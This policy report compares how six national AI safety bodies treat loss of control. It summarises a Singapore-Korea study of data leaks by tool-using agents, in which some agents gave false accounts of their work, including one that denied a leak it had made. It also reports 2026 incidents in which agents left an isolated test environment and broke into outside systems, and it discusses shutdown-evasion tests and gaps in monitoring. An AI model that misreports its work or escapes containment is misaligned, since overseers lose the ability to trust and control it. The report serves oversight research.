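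The members' own additions are the most informative part. France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge. Korea varied the temperature and the size of the models, and found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks. The EU AI Office varied settings in the hacking tests. Korea's institute had named loss of control at its launch, and the EU published its Code of Practice that same month, but neither body added a test of control. France, whose remit omits the risk, did much the same kind of work.

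This favours the view that research follows expertise and access, but only modestly, because the members' joint work may be a poor guide to their own research. Nine bodies that have to agree on a common exercise will tend to choose uncontroversial subjects. The British institute led a joint test built on hacking puzzles even though it had already tested models for the ability to act autonomously in ways that are hard to control.

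### The Singapore-Korea study of data leaks

The institutes of Singapore and Korea followed up one of the July test's findings, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Their choice of subject is also evidence about remits, since it came from the previous test and not from the risk that Korea's institute had named at its launch. Similarly, the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists work with Japan on translating safety benchmarks and with Canada on whether AI judges grade consistently across languages.

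*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers 12 realistic tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The two institutes sorted the ways an agent can leak data into five types:

| Risk type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data awareness | The agent doesn't treat sensitive data as sensitive | A welcome email contains the previous employee's passwords |
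| Audience awareness | Information reaches the wrong people | A business partner receives a note about possibly suing it |
| Policy compliance | The agent breaks an explicit rule on handling data | A customer learns of a risk flag that policy keeps internal |
| Data minimisation | The agent collects or passes on more than the task needs | A summary includes irrelevant personal details |
| Access boundaries | The agent opens systems or records outside the task | A search retrieves files unrelated to the request |

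Each institute developed six of the tasks and built its own test environment. Each then ran three agents ten times on all 12 tasks, for a total of 720 runs across both institutes. Agents A and B used large closed models, and agent C used a large model with openly available weights. A fourth model played the user and graded each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria.

The table gives the percentage of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit.

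| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most runs failed on a detail, since the agents usually met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria. But failures could be systematic. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop asks who the supplier is and what it charges. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C always handled the order correctly but also broke at least one safety criterion each time.

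Some agents gave false accounts of their work. In a refund task, an agent reasoned that it must not share the customer's internal risk flags, included them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it hadn't revealed them. In another task, an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar.

### Problems of grading

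Agent B's score depended heavily on the test set-up. On the same six tasks, it scored 58.3% in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea, although the institutes had tried to align their tests. A single institute's score is therefore weak evidence of how safe an agent is.

An agent can't leak anything if it never reaches the risky step, so in those cases the institutes marked the relevant safety criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety scores. For agent C on Korea's own tasks, this removed 19.1% of the safety criteria. The judge sometimes missed these cases. One agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge praised this as a protective measure, while the human reviewer said that the agent's ability to remove secrets hadn't been tested.

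Reviewers checked a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. Agreement was much higher than in the July test, probably in part because the criteria were narrow and factual. For example, "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to judge than "no sensitive information was disclosed".

The simulated user also made errors. When an agent said it couldn't find a flight booking, the user invented a reservation number and flight times. In around 5% of Singapore's runs, the user began to act as the assistant. The published results also contain a mistake. They list agent A's safety score on Singapore's tasks as 80.0%, but 242 of 284 criteria is 85.2%.

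A test of shutdown evasion would have the same weaknesses. If an agent never notices the order to stop, a careless judge might count it as obedient. Singapore and Korea have learned to check for this and could use that experience in tests of control.

### Why these leaks are failures of reliability

An agent that leaks data while trying to help has made a mistake. In the refund task, the company wanted to keep the risk flags secret. The agent's reasoning showed that it had the same aim, but it failed to act on that reasoning. The company could still switch the agent off, correct its instructions or remove its access to the flags. Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense also requires a tendency to use capabilities against overseers, and the study offers no evidence of one.

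Confusion is a simpler explanation than deception for the agents' false claims, including the false report denying the leak. That report is harder to dismiss, because an agent that wanted to deceive its supervisor would also deny the leak. But the message with the flags was in the same record, where any supervisor could read it. Agents also made false claims when they had no leak to hide, such as telling a new employee that a handbook was attached when it wasn't.

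The institutes could check this by repeating the refund task with a rule that any leak leads to the agent's shutdown. If false reports became more common under that rule, the agent might be hiding its mistakes to keep running, and that would be evidence about control.

An agent that repeatedly reveals information it has decided to withhold comes closer to the EU's broader definition of loss of control, but the harm from a leaked risk flag is far smaller than the harms the Code of Practice covers.

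### Remits and published research compared

| Body | Loss of control in the remit | Nearest published research | Part in the July 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Covered by the AI Act, named in the Code | The joint hacking tests | Ran hacking tests |
| South Korea | Named at the launch, covered in the programme | Data leaks by agents | Varied temperature and model size |
| Canada | Absent at the launch, named in the programme | Funded projects on alignment and on correcting models | Reviewed Farsi, helped analyse the hacking tests |
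| Japan | Absent at the launch, named in the 2026 guide | A catalogue of attacks and an evaluation tool | Reviewed Japanese |
| Singapore | Absent at the launch, covered in advice on agents | Data leaks by agents | Led the work on leaks and fraud |
| France | Absent | Joint tests only | Tried another model and judge prompt |

Korea and Canada show the opposite of what we would expect if naming loss of control drove research. Korea named the risk when it launched its institute but has published no test of it. Canada's announcement didn't mention the risk, but Canadian money, including some of the Catalyst grants, has funded the most relevant research of the six. CIFAR first referred explicitly to losing human control in 2026, after the first of those grants, so the wording may have followed the research.

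The EU is the strongest evidence that naming loss of control changes the research. The Commission set aside part of its AI safety tender for loss of control, which would be hard to explain without the rules it has to enforce. Japan is weaker evidence, because its guide now contains checks on whether people can stop an agent but no research on whether the agent would resist being stopped.

In Singapore, skill in testing agents evidently hasn't been enough to produce tests of control, because somebody also has to decide to run them. The institute has people who can build tests of agents, and its director contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which proposes research on control in some detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites recent guidance on agent hijacking and red teaming, so interest in agents hasn't faded. Even so, the institute has published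 on languages and data leaks rather than control.

Naming loss of control seems to affect research when a law or budget makes it someone's job. Otherwise, expertise, access and the results of the previous project better explain what gets published. France has neither named the risk nor published on it, which fits both explanations.

### Evidence that could change this judgement

The case for naming loss of control would be much weaker if the EU's contractors finished their work and the AI Office still had no usable test of control. It would also be weaker if Korea's institute reached its planned size and kept working on other subjects.

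The planned expansion of Japan's institute could be a good test of the opposing view, that research follows expertise and access, because the institute's plans for testing frontier models concern abuse. If that view is right, some work on control should appear anyway. If well-qualified evaluators with access to the right models look only for abuse, their remit is probably limiting their research.

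Unpublished work limits any judgement for now, particularly the EU's private tests, Korea's confidential evaluations, any classified projects in Canada and whatever INESIA does for the defence secretariat. These bodies might keep serious tests of whether a model evades shutdown secret, so the lack of publications is weaker evidence that no research exists here than it would be for bias or translation.

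The institutes could publish which topics their tests cover without publishing the questions or the results. Outsiders could then see whether anyone was working on loss of control, and developers would learn little that would help them train a model to pass.

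## Whether these institutes should work on loss of control

An institute with 30 staff has to choose what to work on, because two people who spend a year on a test of shutdown evasion can't also check whether chatbots leak patients' records. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted Canada's institute to put severe global risks first, but for most of the institutes the realistic question is whether a few staff should work on loss of control at all. The EU AI Office has to work on it because it enforces rules that cover the risk.

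### The case for leaving it to others

A severe loss of control would probably begin with one of the most capable models, and companies outside these institutes' jurisdictions build most of those. Canada has only one frontier developer, Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. An institute that wants to examine an American model before its release needs the company's consent and perhaps the US government's.

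Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, around ten times the initial annual budget of Canada's institute. Even so, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold back new models from the British testers, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The British institute had already said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

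The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). If a decision in Washington can put Britain's access in doubt for weeks, a smaller institute can hardly plan years of research that depend on it.

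Larger and better-connected teams are also doing this work already. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation review models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, with no right to veto what they publish, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

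The six bodies in this comparison have much less, as far as is publicly known:

| Body | Publicly known access |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal power to insist on access to models on the EU market |
| Canada's institute | OpenAI's "protocols", since April 2026 |
| Japan's institute | A cooperation agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025 |
| South Korea's institute | Confidential evaluations of AI services, announced in January 2025 |
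| Singapore's institute and INESIA | Unclear |

Canada's access to OpenAI's protocols is less impressive than it sounds. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced it, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but "protocols" suggests written procedures, and he didn't mention an unreleased model. Reevely and Osman reported in *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (2026) that when Anthropic let Canadian officials use Mythos in June, the authorised body was the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

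Limited access is a serious obstacle, but the institutes can still do some useful work. Anyone can test a model with openly available weights or buy access to a closed model once it is on sale. Singapore and Korea used both kinds in their study of data leaks. However, findings on older or weaker models may not hold for the newest ones, where the worrying capabilities would appear first.

There is also a strong case for institutes to spend time on present harms. Global News reported that Canada's government disclosed an AI-enabled attack in late 2026, and that a breach of its online export control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Singapore passed a law in 2025 that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images, often of women and children, once they know about them. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, described the law in a panel discussion reproduced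 in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

People who have suffered such harms have good reason to want help with them before anyone studies whether a future model might resist retraining. However, loss of control has become a present worry too. Solomon said in September that the public was concerned about models slipping out of control, according to Narcity. An institute that exists to maintain public trust has to take that concern seriously as well.

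Teo also said that poorly targeted rules can give citizens a "false promise" by making them think the government has protected them when it hasn't. This counts against hasty work on control, because a bad test could mislead citizens in the same way. If a model behaved well only because it had recognised the test, a minister might announce that it was safe. That risk is a good reason to publish a test's weaknesses along with its results, but a weaker reason not to build the test, because somebody has to find those weaknesses before anyone can rely on it.

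Finally, small institutes do some work that nobody else, including the British institute, is likely to do. One example is checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Farsi. Another is the Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Korea's institute is preparing with 26 domestic cases on subjects such as misuse and hallucination, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

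This is the most persuasive argument for specialising, but language skills are useful for research on control too. If a company uses one model to monitor an agent that reasons and writes in Korean, and the monitor misses warning signs it would catch in English, the company has less control over the agent than it thinks. In the Network's second joint test, the automated judge's ratings of Japanese answers often differed from those of human reviewers, so the possibility is worth checking.

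### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and code. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to AFP's *OpenAI reports 'unprecedented' autonomous hack by AI agents* (2026). The agents had left an isolated test environment and communicated with each other to coordinate the attack.

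An OpenAI agent had also entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a government department's generic address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in later that month and set up a task force, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on 'pragmatic' approach to AI regulation, minister says*.

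The research company Transluce found that AI agents had tried to get into the systems of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were simple and failed. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't establish who was responsible, according to RTV Slon's *AI agenti pokušali pristupiti sistemima kanadske vlade*. In September, OpenAI reported six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly (Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

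None of these cases is known to have become a lasting loss of control. There is no public evidence that an agent kept running where its developer couldn't reach it, so the cases don't appear to meet the International AI Safety Report's strict definition. The EU's broader definition fits better, since OpenAI evidently couldn't direct these agents reliably. The cases look like Deviation on Apollo Research's scale.

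Industry critics blame security lapses at the companies (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). Mehta agrees in part in *Out of Bounds* (2026), finding deep flaws both in developers' cybersecurity and in how the United States regulates AI. The critics are probably right that better isolation would have prevented the break-ins. But isolation only removes the opportunity to attack. It doesn't explain why the agents attacked outside systems without being asked, and more capable agents might escape a better sandbox.

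### The case for taking it up

The incidents support the argument that the effects of losing control would cross borders. An American company's agent opened files belonging to the Australian government, and Australia had no part in developing or testing the agent. A country can therefore bear the consequences of a failed test on another continent, whatever its own companies do.

Cross-border effects are a reason for someone to study the risk, but not necessarily for every country to do so. If the British institute finds that a model evades shutdown and shares the result, Canada is better protected without having repeated the work. The case for every country studying the risk is stronger if the larger institutes may be unable to test a model, which looked possible in September 2026, or may not share what they find.

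Relying on foreign developers is the more serious problem. At least ten weeks passed between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. It isn't clear when OpenAI learned of the break-in, but Australia evidently depended on the company to report it. A government with no expertise of its own would also struggle to judge whether the company's explanation was complete.

Teo compares Singapore to an air hub. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it has to care how manufacturers build aircraft because millions of people pass through its airport. The comparison justifies an interest in other countries' models. But she also mentioned maintenance and air traffic management, which are closer to IMDA's advice on deploying agents than to tests of a model's tendencies. A country can do a lot for safety through this kind of operational work while leaving design checks to others, as long as it has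 grounds to trust them.

The need for independent replication gives these institutes grounds to work on loss of control. Singapore and Korea got very different scores for one agent in their study of data leaks. A test of shutdown evasion could be just as sensitive to its set-up, and nobody will know if only one institute runs it. Replicating a test costs much less than inventing one, and it suits institutes that already specialise in careful measurement.

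A second team that copies the first team's prompts, tools and automated judge will probably copy its blind spots too, so it may not be independent. Small institutes would contribute most by changing an important part of the test, such as the language or the agent's working environment.

### How the six authorities responded

The largest joint response came on 9 November 2026, when Macron brought together about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and company executives. The meeting produced the Paris Call, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models that pays particular attention to misuse and to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard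 format. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic promise to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies recognise the value of sharing timely information on "AI control incidents".

The declaration goes further than the missions of France's INESIA, which don't mention loss of control. But it doesn't give INESIA or any other institute a task, a budget or a deadline. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and Google and Meta didn't sign. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the text but thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it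 do?*).

Published lists differ on whether Japan signed. The Dutch government's list includes Japan, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Japan's government says it didn't join, and this is the best evidence because the decision was its own. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said it was too early to settle on a particular approach, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp.

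Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi nevertheless told the meeting that misuse and loss of control are new challenges for national security. She used the literal term for loss of control, 制御の喪失, which the Japanese institute's guide avoids. She added that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and would draw on the institute's expertise as it works with other countries on risk assessment. This could eventually widen the institute's plans for testing frontier models, which so far concern abuse.

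Canada signed the call and has proposed a global "technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors the world's financial system. Solomon said in September that the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. On 3 December he called the matter urgent but would not confirm that the board would go ahead. In July, shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, Canada's institute signed a cooperation memorandum with Korea's, as Khan reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026).

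European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered in September to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning, CityNews reported. The AI Office took a more concrete step by sending developers requests for information. The EU sent no official representatives to the Paris meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) didn't list South Korea or Singapore either. South Korea's presidential AI strategy committee had called in October for faster progress on verification and control. In Singapore, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised in August that safeguards would ensure "people remain in control" as agents become more capable. In *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece on his speech, Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim point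 out that an employee may be able to review ten AI decisions a day but not 10,000. They argue that companies also need ways to detect when an agent crosses its limits and to contain the damage.

### Where the two sides part

People who want small institutes to specialise in other areas often doubt that loss of control is likely. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, complained in September that figures such as a 10% chance of human extinction are a "gut vibe check" presented as a measurement. He is right that nobody can calculate such a number from the available data, but that doesn't make the risk small.

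The disagreement about the 2026 incidents is more useful because future events could help settle it. If break-ins stop once companies repair their test environments, poor security was probably the main problem. If agents keep escaping from well-built environments, or begin to hide their escapes, the case for studying their tendencies becomes much stronger. Regular incident reports would help show which is happening, but only if developers report their failures fully.

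The sides also disagree about whether the institutes can get access to developers' systems. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a developer can open its systems to outsiders when it wants to, but METR is an American organisation with a long record of testing agents. The Japanese institute's agreement brings it closer to such access than the other four institutes without legal powers. The sceptics' argument about access will be much weaker if Japan's enlarged institute gets unreleased models and can choose its own tests, but it will prove largely right if the institute gets them only for cybersecurity checks.

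METR's experience with six evaluators suggests that a team's size matters less than its access and experience. Two or three people at an institute with neither would struggle to find anything that the British had missed in an unreleased model. They could still rerun a published shutdown test in Korean, Japanese or French on a model already on sale, and check by hand whether the automated judge graded the responses correctly. The larger institutes are unlikely to do this modest project for them.
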